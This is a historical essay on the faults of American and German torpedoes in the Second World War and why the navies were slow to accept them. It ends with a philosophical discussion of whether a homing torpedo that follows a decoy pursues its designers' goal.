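### The magnetic exploder

The Mark 14's exploder, the Mark 6, could fire on impact or in response to a ship's effect on the earth's magnetic field. The magnetic method was meant to explode the torpedo a few feet beneath the keel, where ships had no armour. According to a U.S. Naval Institute article, the sensor was a coil wound tightly around a 34-inch rod of magnetic alloy. When the torpedo ran under a steel hull, the field through the coil changed quickly and produced a voltage. The voltage switched on a current, which released a spring that drove the firing pins.

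The coil depended on changes in the horizontal part of the magnetic field, which a ship disturbs more sharply in some parts of the world than in others. The earth's field is horizontal at the magnetic equator and vertical at the magnetic poles. At Newport it slopes at about 60 degrees. Where the field is steep, the horizontal disturbance changes quickly as a torpedo approaches, and fastest almost directly beneath the keel. Nearer the equator, the change is more gradual and is fastest farther from the keel. An exploder that worked well off New England could therefore fire in the wrong place or not at all in the tropical Pacific.

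Before the war, the Navy tested the magnetic exploder with live warheads only twice. In May 1926, Newport fired two older Mark 10 torpedoes at the hulk of the submarine L-8. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, the first passed underneath without exploding and the second broke the boat in two. The Bureau's history mentions no failure and describes the first shot as sinking L-8. The two-shot version is more credible because the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* describes an official photograph of a torpedo's bubble trail passing under L-8 with no explosion.

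One success in two attempts is almost no evidence of reliability. An exploder that worked 5 per cent of the time and one that worked 95 per cent of the time would each produce that result about once in every ten pairs of attempts. Yet the magnetic exploder had no further destructive tests before the war.

Other tests continued, mostly at the same magnetic latitude. In at least one exception, the cruiser USS Indianapolis fired about a hundred trial shots within 10 degrees of the equator. These used practice heads in which the exploder set off a small charge of guncotton. It is unclear why they did not expose the problem. In 1939 Newport reported unexplained premature explosions. A visiting physicist found four causes in about a week and reported that the station's engineers were not using proper tests.

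Some torpedoes exploded early because the coil responded to any change in the magnetic field through it, including changes caused by the torpedo's own turning. The exploder armed after 450 yards, and a torpedo that had not settled on its course and depth by then might explode. The Bureau later suggested arming it at 700 yards. Other torpedoes exploded when they reached the target's magnetic field, as much as 50 feet short of the hull.

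On 9 April 1943, USS Tunny fired all ten of its tubes at three Japanese aircraft carriers from close range. Cox concludes that seven of the torpedoes would have hit, but they exploded too soon and only lightly damaged one carrier. The crew heard seven explosions and learned only later, from intelligence reports, that all were premature.

Submariners thought about 10 per cent of their torpedoes exploded early, while the Bureau's analysis of combat reports gave no more than 2 per cent. Both figures are estimates, and the Bureau's is probably too low, because an explosion just short of a ship looks much like a hit through a periscope, and crews would have reported it as one.

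On 24 June 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his submarines to switch off the magnetic feature. The Bureau's history gives the date as 24 July, but Cox, the U.S. Naval Institute and the Naval Submarine League give June.

### The contact exploder

With the magnetic feature off, the torpedo had to explode on impact. The blow was supposed to dislodge a ring and release a spring, which would drive a small block upwards along two guide rods. Two firing pins on the block would then strike the percussion caps. The block moved at right angles to the torpedo's motion, so a sudden stop pressed it forwards against the rods.

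The force on the rods was the mass of the block times its deceleration. If a torpedo's nose crumples over about the same distance at any speed, the deceleration increases with the square of the speed. The mechanism had worked well in a 33.5-knot torpedo. At the Mark 14's 46.3 knots, the force was 1.9 times as great, or (46.3/33.5)². The greater force bent the rods, so the block lost speed to friction or the pins missed the caps.

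The exploder failed most often on the best-aimed shots, which struck the hull at right angles. It worked more often after a glancing blow, which stopped the torpedo less abruptly.

In the late 1930s, Newport's engineers tested the mechanism and fitted a stronger spring to overcome the friction. This worked at the speeds of the time, but torpedoes then became faster, and nobody found out before the war that the spring was now too weak.

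The best-known evidence comes from USS Tinosa's attack on the 19,000-ton tanker Tonan Maru No. 3 between Palau and Truk on 24 July 1943. The Submarine Force Museum's account draws on the patrol report of her captain, Lieutenant Commander L. R. Daspit. Two of the first four torpedoes hit and exploded, and the tanker stopped. Daspit then had time to move into an almost ideal position, about 875 yards away and square to the ship's side. The last nine torpedoes all hit, but none exploded. Daspit wrote that he found it hard to convince himself he had seen one of them hit the tanker, turn to the right and jump clear of the water.

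Tinosa had fired 15 torpedoes. Accounts differ on whether a second salvo, fired between the first four and the last nine, also exploded, but they agree that the last nine were duds. Daspit kept the sixteenth torpedo for examination, and the base at Pearl Harbor found nothing wrong with it. A design fault would be expected to produce this result, because the torpedo matched its drawings and the rods bent only on impact. Within a month, USS Haddock hit another tanker twice and then fired 11 more torpedoes at it without an explosion.

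### The cliff and the drop tests

Lockwood had by then taken command of the Pacific Fleet's submarines at Pearl Harbor. From 31 August 1943, submariners there fired live torpedoes at the cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island. According to the Submarine Force Museum, two of the three torpedoes exploded. Three shots at an uneven rock face could not establish a failure rate, but they left a dud to examine. Taking it apart was dangerous but revealed the bent guides.

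The submariners then dropped warheads onto steel plates from a crane. They replaced the explosive with sand but left the exploders in. The test was easy to repeat, and it let them choose the angle of impact. About 70 per cent of the exploders failed when they struck the plate squarely, and about half as many failed at an oblique angle.

The Bureau's history gives the drop height as 900 feet, which must be a misprint for the 90 feet in other accounts. An object that falls 90 feet lands at about 45 knots, close to the speed of a Mark 14. After a 900-foot fall, it would land at more than 140 knots, too fast to simulate the torpedo's impact.

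If 70 per cent of square hits were duds, nine duds in a row would happen in only about one in 25 such attacks. Either Tinosa was unlucky as well as badly armed, or the torpedoes failed more often against a ship's side than against the plates. The Bureau's history comes close to the first explanation when it says that Tinosa's patrol exaggerated the problem.

The Bureau ran its own tests in Chesapeake Bay, firing torpedoes at armour plates hung in the water, and found the same fault. It preferred to fix the fault with a stronger spring. Engineers at Pearl Harbor instead made the block lighter, using aluminium alloy rather than steel, which reduced the force on the rods at any speed. The Bureau accepted the lighter block and combined it with a stronger spring. Later exploders replaced the moving pins with a ball switch and an electric detonator.

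### How one fault hid another

The three faults took effect one after another during an attack, so a torpedo that failed because of the first gave no evidence about the other two.

A crew that wants to hit the side of a ship drawing 15 feet sets the torpedo to run at 10 feet. It runs at 20 feet and passes five feet under the keel, where the magnetic exploder may fire and sink the ship. If it does, the crew reports a successful contact shot. If the crew instead follows the Bureau's advice of early 1942 and sets the torpedo to run 10 feet beneath the keel, it passes 20 feet beneath. At that distance the exploder may not fire, or the torpedo may explode too far from the hull to do much damage. The crew then reports a miss and may blame its own aim.

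Once the crew corrects the depth, the torpedo approaches the ship's side at a depth of 10 feet, but the magnetic exploder may fire before it arrives. The crew sees a column of water beside the ship and may count a hit. The torpedo regularly strikes the hull and depends on the contact exploder only after somebody switches off the magnetic feature.

For this reason, fixing one fault could make the torpedo look worse. Correcting the depth in August 1942 brought more hits but also more premature explosions and duds. Switching off the magnetic feature before correcting the depth was no better. USS Sargo fired 12 torpedoes at four targets on 24 December 1941, and none hit. Her captain had the magnetic feature switched off on that patrol. With the feature off and the depth still wrong, a torpedo set to hit a ship's side could pass underneath without exploding.

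The magnetic and contact features also shared the same firing pins. A successful magnetic detonation showed that the spring could drive the pins into the caps, but only in a torpedo that had not just hit something. The successful shot at L-8 therefore provided no evidence about whether the rods would bend on impact.

This confusion also made combat statistics unreliable. In mid-1943, a report from the Pacific submarine command listed over 600 hits but only nine contact-exploder failures in more than 1,800 firings. The Bureau conceded in its history that these reports were inaccurate. According to Cox, some captains had also switched off the magnetic feature without permission and exaggerated the size of their targets to explain why they had used so many torpedoes.

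### What the pre-war trials left out

The Navy never fired a production Mark 14 with a live warhead at a real target before the war. Cox explains that an upward-looking camera replaced the magnetic sensor in the exercise torpedoes. If the camera showed the torpedo passing beneath the ship, the testers counted the shot as a success.

By that standard, a torpedo that ran ten feet too deep passed. So did one whose magnetic exploder would have failed under that ship, because the camera did not need a magnetic field. The contact exploder went untested because it never hit anything. The trials could reveal bad steering or engine trouble, and they presumably helped to make the Mark 14 run straight, but they could not reveal any of its three main faults.

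The testers had reason to protect their torpedoes and targets. A torpedo cost about $10,000, which the Naval Submarine League compares to the price of a fighter aircraft's airframe. The Navy once offered the Bureau the hulk of the destroyer Ericsson, which was due for scrapping, as a target for the magnetic exploder. The Bureau declined the offer, which prohibited a live warhead and required the Bureau to pay for refloating the ship if the test sank her.

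Cost explains the failure to test for premature explosions better than the failure to test for duds. If 70 per cent of contact exploders failed on square hits, three live shots, costing about $30,000, would have had a 97 per cent chance of producing at least one dud. If 10 per cent of torpedoes exploded prematurely, the Navy would have needed 29 shots for a 95 per cent chance of seeing even one premature explosion. That many live shots would have cost twice the $143,000 the Navy had allocated to develop the Mark 14, although practice heads that recorded when the exploder fired could have detected the problem more cheaply.

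Cost is a poor excuse for missing the depth error, because a practice torpedo that passes through a net survives and can run again, as the ones at Albany could. The hydrodynamics that explained the error was available in the 1930s, but even crews who had never heard of it could have found the error from a hole in a net.

Until the summer of 1941, secrecy also kept the magnetic exploder from the fleet, which used an otherwise identical dummy, the Mark 5. The Bureau's history points out that torpedoes ran under targets in fleet practice, so crews could have tested the magnetic feature many times if they had been allowed to use it.

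### The German trials

Germany's torpedoes also ran too deep at the start of the war, but its testers had already measured the error. At Eckernförde, on the Baltic, they fired torpedoes with practice heads into a net marked in metres. In December 1936, a straight-running, compressed-air G7a set for 4 metres hit the net at 6.5 metres. The electric G7e, also straight-running, ran 2.75 metres too deep. Another 68 shots in June 1937 showed errors of 1 metre at long range and 1.8 metres at short range.

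The remedy was a new spring for the depth gear, which seemed to work in 49 test shots. But those shots used experimental torpedoes, and the engineer in charge wanted more trials. Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, who headed the establishment and later faced a court martial, overruled him. Torpedoes with the new spring did not begin to appear until January 1939. In May, net firings showed that they still had serious depth problems, but the report did not reach the Torpedo Inspectorate, the authority above Wehr's. Germany thus went to war with a fault that an independent standard for depth had already revealed.

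Not all the German depth trials were this good. In February 1938, testers fired 27 torpedoes that ships had brought back from the Spanish Civil War. Twenty failed, 13 because of the engine, five because of the depth gear and two because of the steering. The trial tested the engines severely but was a poor test of depth-keeping, because the testers ran the torpedoes at top speed, where the depth recorder did not work properly.

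The navy had much weaker evidence for the contact pistol. It approved the pistol in 1928 after two shots at a suspended plate. Both torpedoes missed the plate and glanced off a beam attached to it, but they exploded, and the testers counted this as a success. The specification required the pistol to work when the torpedo met a hull at an angle as shallow as 21 degrees. Two more shots in 1938 suggested that it did so only if the torpedo had rolled no more than 5 degrees. With a roll of 10 degrees, it was reliable only at angles above 50 degrees. The navy added a steel tip to the nose without testing the change.

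The German pistol failed on glancing hits, the kind on which the American exploder worked best, so each navy would have needed to test over a range of angles. Calm water at Eckernförde also made a large roll less likely than in the Atlantic.

Testers passed each magnetic pistol through a strong magnetic field and approved it if it reacted. This showed that the pistol could respond, but not how strong a field it needed. That was the important question, because a pistol that was too sensitive would fire early and one that was not sensitive enough would not fire at all. Testers also fired two armed torpedoes at the old ships Niobe and Weserland, and both worked. According to Wehr, these shots were mainly meant to demonstrate how much damage an explosion under a ship could do.

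The practice head used in the German trials was clearly better than its American counterpart because it weighed the same as the warhead and so did not change how the torpedo ran. It carried a light, which observers watched pass beneath a floating target. But this method, like Newport's camera, could not distinguish a torpedo at the right depth from one that was somewhat too deep.

The last cause of deep running was discovered only in January 1942, when the captain of U-94 inspected his torpedoes at sea. The German depth gear compared the water pressure outside with the pressure of air sealed in a chamber at normal atmospheric pressure. Inside a submerged U-boat, the air pressure rose as the crew released compressed air, and some of this air leaked into the chamber. The torpedo then ran deeper to balance the extra pressure. About 10 metres of seawater exert the same pressure as the atmosphere,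 so a rise of a tenth of an atmosphere in the chamber would send the torpedo about a metre too deep.

A perfect net at Eckernförde would have missed this fault in a torpedo straight from a workshop, because the fault developed later, during weeks at sea. An acceptance test therefore needs both an independent standard and a torpedo in the state in which a crew will fire it.

Japan tested its torpedoes with live warheads against real ships, and Cox credits these tests for the torpedoes' reliability. The tests probably helped, but they may not be the only reason, because the Japanese torpedoes relied on a simple contact explosion and had no magnetic exploder that could fail.

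### How the Mark 24's tests differed

The Mark 24, the American homing torpedo, was in development while the Navy was investigating the Mark 14. Bell Telephone Laboratories made 192 runs with its experimental models, averaging about one a day. Harvard made a comparable number with its own design, according to the Naval Submarine League. A Bell torpedo first steered successfully by sound both horizontally and vertically on 22 July 1942.

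The engineers also tested the parts separately while they could still change the design. Bell's production version combined features of Harvard's model with improvements based on the test runs. Once the factory was producing torpedoes, Harvard dropped a series of them from Catalina flying boats. These drops tested production weapons in nearly the conditions of their actual use, a kind of test the Mark 14 never had before the war.

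The number of runs probably mattered less than how the teams used them. Newport had also tested the Mark 14 extensively, and 192 more runs with the same recorder would have produced the same reassuring results. The Mark 24's two teams could compare their designs and notice if one torpedo did something the other did not. Newport had no second team's design to compare with its own, because it had held a monopoly on American torpedo development since 1923.

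The Mark 24 was also an easier case in one respect, because it ran at only 12 knots. A flow error that amounted to seven feet of depth in a 46-knot torpedo would have been about six inches at that speed, so its builders could have made the Mark 14's mistake with the depth gear and hardly noticed.

In 1943 Rear Admiral William Blandy, chief of the Bureau of Ordnance, made it a permanent rule that Newport could not adopt any torpedo device as standard until it had passed a test as close as possible to battle conditions. This would have excluded light exercise heads and required proper trials of both exploder features. But the rule did not specify how testers should measure the results. Even if they had fired a Mark 14 with a full-weight head at top speed from a submerged submarine, the old recorder would not have shown the error caused by the flow. Newport's range eventually got sonic instruments,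 which could locate a running torpedo without using the pressure on its hull.

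## Why did the navies take so long to accept the failures?

Complaints about American and German straight-running (non-homing) torpedoes went to the people who had designed, tested and approved them. Those people had reassuring test results, while the captains' evidence was scattered and sometimes false. The US Navy took 21 months of war to find and correct the three main faults of the Mark 14. The German navy had a usable contact pistol after about nine months but took more than two years to find the last cause of deep running.

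### Complaints and replies, 1941–1943

The Bureau of Ordnance had evidence of the depth fault before Pearl Harbor. Newport's tests in October 1941 suggested that the Mark 14 ran four feet deeper than set, but according to the Naval Submarine League the Bureau did not tell the submarine commands. On 5 January 1942 it warned them that the Mark 10, an older torpedo, ran four feet deeper than set. Crews corrected for this by setting a shallower depth, and could have done the same with the Mark 14.

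Submarines were already failing in combat. USS Sargo made eight attacks on her first patrol, and every target escaped, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Sargo I (SS-188)*. Matthews (2011), in *Mark XIV Torpedo Case Study*, repeats a documentary's count that submarines fired at least 96 Mark 14s in 45 attacks during the first weeks of fighting around Luzon and sank three ships.

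In late January the Bureau sent a team under a torpedo expert, Lieutenant Commander Walker, to Pearl Harbor. A staff officer there said that Walker interrupted a drill, turned a torpedo's gyroscope backwards and told the officer to lock it in place, but that the officer noticed and corrected it. By this account, Walker pointed out no faults in the crews' procedures but still blamed them in the report. The officer was hardly neutral, since Walker was judging the officer's work. But the team fired no test shots, and the Bureau then repeated that the Mark 14 ran at its set depth, three months after Newport's test had suggested otherwise.

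Rear Admiral William Blandy, the Bureau's chief, ordered more tests, which again showed an error of four feet. He told the commander of the Pacific Fleet's submarines on 30 March, and the Bureau told the other submarine forces on 29 April. The figure was still too small, and the light exercise heads were a plausible explanation for the error, which may have discouraged Newport from looking for another cause.

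Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood's net firings in Australia in June showed an error of about 11 feet. The Bureau replied that his torpedoes were badly balanced. He repeated the test and got the same result. At Pearl Harbor, meanwhile, Rear Admiral R. H. English sided with the Bureau and blamed the crews for lacking initiative.

Admiral Ernest King, the Chief of Naval Operations, then intervened. The Bureau tested again and on 1 August acknowledged an error of ten feet, six weeks after the first net firing. The Bureau's official history credits King with ordering the net firings. Lockwood probably began them and King stepped in afterwards, as Cox and the League describe, because the Bureau is unlikely to have dismissed a test that King had ordered.

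The Navy took longer to accept the magnetic exploder's failures. The Bureau responded to reports of premature explosions with a series of adjustments, including a battery to replace the exploder's generator and new instructions for different latitudes. Nearly all the captains who suspected the exploder asked to switch it off, but their superiors refused. By early 1943 Lockwood commanded the submarines at Pearl Harbor. Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal* describes his visit to Washington after disappointing results that March. He told a conference that if the Bureau could not supply working torpedoes, somebody should design a boat hook for ripping the plates off Japanese ships. Blandy, an old friend, accused Lockwood of discrediting the Bureau.

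Lockwood instead went to Admiral Chester Nimitz, the fleet commander. The evidence included decoded Japanese radio messages reporting premature explosions. Nimitz agreed promptly, and the order to disable the magnetic feature went out on 24 June 1943.

It did not cover the submarines based in Australia, which Rear Admiral Ralph Christie now commanded. Christie had led the exploder's development as a young officer. According to the Bureau's history, he was not satisfied with the exploder either, but feared that the Navy would drop the idea altogether if both commands stopped using it. He gave way in December 1943 according to the League, or by the spring of 1944 according to the Bureau.

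| Fault | Clear warning in the war | Navy's response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running too deep | Failed attacks, December 1941 | Bureau accepts ten-foot error, 1 August 1942 | About 8 months |
| Magnetic exploder | Sargo's captain disables it, December 1941 | Nimitz's order, 24 June 1943 | 18 months |
| Contact exploder | Tinosa's duds, 24 July 1943 | First submarine sails with a full load of reliable torpedoes, 30 September 1943 | About 2 months |

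The last row understates how long the Navy took to accept the fault, because captains had reported duds almost from the start of the war. The other two faults had made those reports hard to interpret.

### What happened to the captains

The League reports that Sargo's captain, Lieutenant Commander Tyrrell Jacobs, got into considerable trouble for switching off the magnetic feature. The torpedoes still ran too deep, and Invention & Technology's *Hit Or Miss* counts 13 shots that December without a hit, so Jacobs had no results to justify his decision.

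Some captains secretly switched off the torpedo's magnetic feature and then exaggerated the size of their targets. Cox does not say how many did this, so it is unclear how common it was. But their reports must have misled anyone who used them to judge the torpedo, because a hit made with the magnetic feature off would have counted as evidence that it worked.

Honest mistakes also distorted the record. Pacific submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942, and their commands credited them with 211 sinkings. Post-war analysis of Japanese records reduced the count to 109, which raised the estimated number of torpedoes fired per sinking from about seven to about 13.

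The Navy removed many captains for poor results. The Strategy Bridge, an online strategy journal, estimates that it removed 30 per cent in the first year. Some of them did badly for reasons other than faulty torpedoes. Within five hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Navy ordered its submarines to sink all Japanese shipping, which it had not trained them to do. Peacetime exercises had favoured cautious captains, and some of those captains did badly in the new role. A timid captain and a bold one with faulty torpedoes could both return without sinking a ship, and the Navy could not tell them apart without testing the torpedoes.

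Submariners joked bitterly that the Bureau defined a dud as "a skipper's alibi to explain his miss". The Bureau did have some reason to suspect the captains. Some reported hits with more than 60 per cent of their shots and others with under 10 per cent, using the same equipment in the same theatre. This gap was good evidence that the captains or their circumstances differed, but poor evidence that the torpedo worked, because a design fault would lower everyone's hit rate.

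### The German inquiry and trial

German captains met the same response. When Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, first asked about failures in 1939, the torpedo experts suggested that crews were covering for their captains' poor aim. Wright (2010) finds this unconvincing in *Wolves Without Teeth*, a thesis that draws on German naval records. Prewar training required a captain to complete 132 simulated attacks before firing a real torpedo.

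Rear Admiral Oskar Wehr, the head of the torpedo testing establishment, had a better explanation. In early September 1939 the establishment had fired 215 torpedoes through nets, and they had kept their depth badly. Wehr did not report the results. On 8 October the heads of the torpedo agencies met to discuss Dönitz's order to stop using the magnetic pistol. The order made depth much more important, because a contact pistol works only if the torpedo strikes the hull. Nobody at the meeting mentioned the depth-keeping problem. Two junior officers later reminded Wehr of it, and he then sent the Torpedo Inspectorate, which oversaw the establishment, a report that recommended a depth setting without saying that anything was wrong.

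The failures became impossible to ignore in April 1940, when Germany invaded Norway. U-boats made 38 attacks there, including four on battleships and 14 on cruisers. They sank one freighter, and two U-boats were lost. Dönitz thought that reliable torpedoes would have sunk at least one battleship, seven cruisers, seven destroyers and five transports. That estimate was probably too high. Grand Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, later had a passage added to Dönitz's war diary that attributed 41.8 per cent of the mishaps to ordinary misses, which still left most of them with some other cause.

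Günther Prien, the most famous U-boat captain, had four torpedoes left when he came upon ten Allied transports on 20 April, but he did not attack. He told Dönitz that crews could not go on fighting with "wooden swords".

Raeder appointed a commission the same day, with members from the U-boat command and the Torpedo Inspectorate. By 1 May, new tests had shown how unreliable the contact pistol was. Dönitz learned that the navy had approved it after two partly successful shots, which he called "criminal". Three days later the Germans captured the British submarine HMS Seal with 12 torpedoes aboard, and studied their simpler pistols. On 1 June Dönitz ordered crews to use only contact firing, with an improved electrical contact in the pistol.

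Sinkings rose sharply, and Dönitz mentioned torpedo failures in his diary only once in the following 13 months. The torpedoes still had a depth fault throughout that period, so the diary shows that success had reduced the pressure to look for faults.

In July 1940, the inquiry blamed Wehr and several engineers, and Raeder removed Wehr from his post. In December 1941, the court convicted Wehr and two engineers, Schreiber and Rothemund, and sentenced them to two to four years, of which they served about six months. It acquitted Vice Admiral Götting, the head of the Inspectorate. The Naval Submarine League says four senior officers were found guilty, but Wright's account is more reliable because it is based on the court records. The trial came too late to cause the repairs of May and June 1940, though the commission may well have sped them up.

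Wright divides the blame differently from the court. Wright holds the high command mainly responsible for the pistols, because it had cleared the contact and magnetic types for service before Wehr took over and repeatedly refused to provide ships for tests in rough seas. Wright assigns Wehr much of the blame for the depth fault, but only from 20 June 1939, when he returned from leave and found test results showing that the new depth spring had not worked.

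Wehr told the court that reporting a fault without a remedy would have damaged morale at the front. But Germany was not yet at war in June 1939, and crews were bound to discover the fault once fighting began. He also argued that the navy expected the magnetic pistol to make exact depth unimportant. This was a common belief, but a magnetic pistol also fails if the torpedo passes too far below the hull.

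### Testing the explanations

**Tight budgets** explain the missing pre-war tests better than the wartime delay. The US Navy's entire budget averaged less than $350 million a year between 1923 and 1934. But even Blandy did not accept this as an excuse, and wrote in a rebuke to Newport that much of the work "could and should have been accomplished years ago", even with peacetime funds. Once the war began, the Navy was short of torpedoes, and some submarines sailed with old Mark 10s or with Mark 15s built for destroyers. But this shortage was no reason to avoid net tests, because they did not use torpedoes up.

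Secrecy delayed the discovery of faults in the magnetic exploder, since crews could not use it until 1941 and even the staff at Newport working on it had only a vague idea of its purpose. Secrecy can't explain the dispute over depth, because crews already knew how the depth gear worked. Secret projects could also include outsiders. The Naval Research Laboratory showed its radar work to the Army and Bell Telephone Laboratories in 1937, and brought in the Radio Corporation of America the next year.

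Local politics helped give Newport its monopoly. According to Matthews, New England's members of Congress were worried about jobs and persuaded the government after the First World War to close a rival torpedo station at Alexandria, Virginia. This explains why nobody else was designing torpedoes, but not why Newport trusted its depth recorder.

The monopoly slowed Newport down. It worked on an electric torpedo after the First World War, at one stage with one machinist, who was only occasionally available. In 1928 it lost its new model on the test range and took two years to find it, and in 1931 the Bureau closed the project. In March 1942 the Bureau gave the job to the Westinghouse company, which delivered test models of the Mark 18 within four months. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Westinghouse had a captured German torpedo to copy and Newport's experience to draw on. The Bureau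 later moved much of its torpedo production to civilian contractors, which the thesis *Torpedoes and the gun club* (1991) attributes to the failure of the Bureau's existing system. The new manufacturers started at a disadvantage because many of Newport's production methods existed only in workers' memories or a foreman's notebook.

The best-supported explanation for the delay is that one organisation designed, built and approved the torpedo. The Bureau relied on Newport to check the depth, so a captain's complaint went back to the people who would have to admit the mistake. The disputes over depth and the magnetic exploder ended only after Lockwood gathered independent evidence and a more senior admiral acted on it.

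The German case shows that creating a separate tester is not enough. In 1937 the navy set up a Torpedo Testing Command to check what Wehr's establishment produced. Wehr's staff resented the command and, according to Götting's chief of staff, almost always rejected its advice. The command had no orders to test the depth gear and was busy with new ships. The Inspectorate was too short-staffed to supervise anyone properly. Wehr's establishment made more than 90 changes to the G7a torpedo without reporting them to the Inspectorate.

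The Strategy Bridge also blames the American submarine commanders' lack of a single representative in Washington. They were spread among three fleets, while naval aviation had its own bureau there. This probably weakened the submariners' complaints, but aviators had serious torpedo trouble too, despite their bureau. Tests in late 1942 and 1943 found 12 major flaws in the air-dropped Mark 13, and Cox dates its substantial improvement to mid-1944, later than the Mark 14's.

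Sims (2017), in *Damn the torpedoes*, goes further and argues that the Bureau's denial was inevitable, drawing on sociologists of science and of risky technologies to claim that theories of how people construct knowledge can predict each of the Bureau's responses. This helps explain why competent engineers might dismiss contrary evidence, but "inevitable" is too strong. English and Lockwood served in the same navy and heard similar complaints in 1942, but only Lockwood tested the torpedo. The Bureau's own behavior also changed. In 1943 it investigated the contact exploder promptly, after it had lost two arguments and Tinosa had returned with unusually clear evidence.

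### How the Mark 24 programme was organised

The homing Mark 24 went from first meeting to first sinking in 17 months, while the Navy was still arguing about the Mark 14. The National Defense Research Committee ran the project, so it did not depend on Newport. The Navy described what it needed and let others choose the design.

The two rival laboratories, Harvard and Bell, had outside help. General Electric made the motors, and the Navy's David Taylor Model Basin designed the hull and propellers. The Navy also paid Brush Development to build a different homing torpedo, the Mark 30, in case the Mark 24 failed. The Naval Submarine League cites an estimate that competition saved a full year, though nobody can check how long a single laboratory would have taken.

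Rivalry probably helped more because the laboratories shared their results. Germany's torpedo agencies were also rivals, but they competed for staff and authority and withheld information from each other.

The Mark 24's engineers were also in an easier position than Newport's. Their weapon had not yet been declared ready, so finding faults was a normal part of the work. Newport's engineers would have had to admit that a torpedo already at sea did not work. The comparison therefore supports using rival teams during development, but it is weaker evidence about how an organisation should handle complaints once a weapon is in service.

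### The case for the Bureau

Submariners have overstated their own part in the repairs. The Naval Submarine League quotes a distinguished submariner who wrote, more than 50 years later, that the operating forces had solved all three problems "without help from Newport or Washington". The League calls this an overstatement, and the record supports the League. The Bureau issued the kits that permanently corrected the depth gear. It recommended a stronger spring for the contact exploder before the end of 1942, months before Tinosa's attack, although it did not realize how serious the duds were. Its own tests in 1943 revealed the same fault that Lockwood's tests had, and the final repair combined both sides' remedies.

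The Bureau also maintained that the Mark 14 was basically a good torpedo, and the repaired weapon's service until 1980 supports that claim. But this is a weak defence of the delay. If modest changes to the depth gear and the exploder were enough to make the torpedo reliable, the Navy could have had a reliable one much sooner.

### The Falklands War, 1982

Submarines still had unreliable torpedoes four decades later. On 2 May 1982 the British submarine HMS Conqueror sank the Argentine cruiser General Belgrano with Mark 8s, a straight-running type that British submarines had used off Norway in 1940. Conqueror also carried the Tigerfish, a much newer homing torpedo that the crew could steer through a wire, but it had a reputation for being unreliable. The Mark 8 also had a heavier warhead, so distrust of the Tigerfish was not necessarily the reason for the choice.

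The Argentine submarine San Luis attacked British warships several times that May with German-made torpedoes, also wire-guided and capable of homing, but damaged none of the ships. Different accounts attribute the failures to broken guidance wires, a failed fire-control computer and mistakes in preparing the torpedoes. None of these causes involves misidentification, and they suggest that homing torpedoes still had the older problems of reliability and preparation.

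The Navy League of Australia's *25th Anniversary of the Falklands War Special* argues that navies everywhere forget old lessons, partly because they build "low expectations and too much 'safety'" into their exercises. The American exercises of the 1930s fit that description well, since crews always set their torpedoes to pass beneath the target.

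## Does a system that follows a signal have the goal its designers intended?

A T5 that followed a noisemaker was working as its engineers had built it, so better tests would not have stopped it from doing so. But the German navy wanted it to hit the escort. Whether the torpedo made a mistake depends on whether its goal was to hit the escort or to follow the noise. Philosophers and scientists have argued about the goals of such machines since before the T5 was first used in battle.

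### A torpedo as an example of purpose

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) began the debate with *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, a short essay that used a homing torpedo as an example of a purposeful machine. They wanted to make purpose a respectable scientific idea again. Scientists distrusted teleology, or explanation by goals, because it seemed to need a cause that came after its effect. The essay avoids this problem by defining purpose through behaviour that an outside observer can see.

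According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to calculate where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as a process that reduces the gap between the present state and an intended one.

The essay sorts behaviour in four steps:

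- Behaviour is active if the object supplies the energy for it, as a torpedo does, and passive if it does not, like the flight of a thrown stone.
- Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed to a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event.
- Purposeful behaviour uses feedback if signals from the goal correct it along the way.
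- Feedback behaviour is predictive if the object heads for the place where its goal is going to be, as a cat does when it chases a mouse. An amoeba just follows the source.

By this definition, a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful". A clock is not purposeful, because its movement has no final condition, and neither is a gun, because somebody can just as well fire it at random.

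The T5 steered towards the noise without predicting the ship's path, so it is like the essay's amoeba. The straight-running Mark 14 received no signals from the ship, so it is more like the essay's snake, which gets no further information from a frog once it has begun to strike. The Mark 14's gyroscope used feedback, but only to hold a heading.

If a torpedo is "intrinsically" purposeful, meaning that its purpose lies in its own behaviour, its builders' wishes do not settle what that purpose is. This matters when the torpedo follows a decoy instead of the target they intended.

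### Taylor's objections and the reply

The philosopher Richard Taylor thought these definitions were far too broad. In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), he pointed out that even a motionless object would "behave" if the things around it moved. The essay that gave the definitions also never explained "correlation", although its definition of a goal depended on the word. In the philosophical survey *Teleology* (2024), Tugby recounts another of Taylor's examples, a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind. The pendulum swings back to its lowest point much as a purposeful machine returns to its goal, yet few people would say it has a purpose.

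Taylor's most damaging objection in the torpedo's case was that nobody could identify the goal of a machine's behaviour without tacitly assuming a human purpose. A T5 that struck a ship ended up next to a hull, near a propeller and at the loudest point in the area, and it was destroyed soon afterwards. All of these were final conditions, and an observer picks the hull as the goal because they know what torpedoes are for.

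Rosenblueth and Wiener, two of the essay's three authors, replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything they had written. According to Tugby, they accepted that purpose comes in degrees and that even a magnetic compass has a little of it. They also proposed testing for purpose by putting the machine in different situations and observing whether it changes its behaviour to reach the same result.

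They did not want to define a machine's goal by its designer's intention, because the two can differ. Their example was a weapon that pursues and kills people its designer never meant it to harm. The torpedo that chased the carrier HMS Biter showed the same problem, correcting its course as persistently as it would have when chasing a U-boat, its intended target.

Taylor still disagreed, and argued that purposeful behaviour requires a desire and a belief, though not necessarily conscious ones. A decoyed T5 has no beliefs, so by that standard only the crew and the engineers could be mistaken.

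Rosenblueth and Wiener were right that what a machine pursues can differ from what its designer wanted, but their test cannot always identify what it is pursuing. A T5 that follows an escort through several turns passes the test both for steering towards escorts and for steering towards noise. One way to distinguish the two is to tow a noisemaker behind the escort and see which one the torpedo follows.

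### What a torpedo seeks when no ship is there

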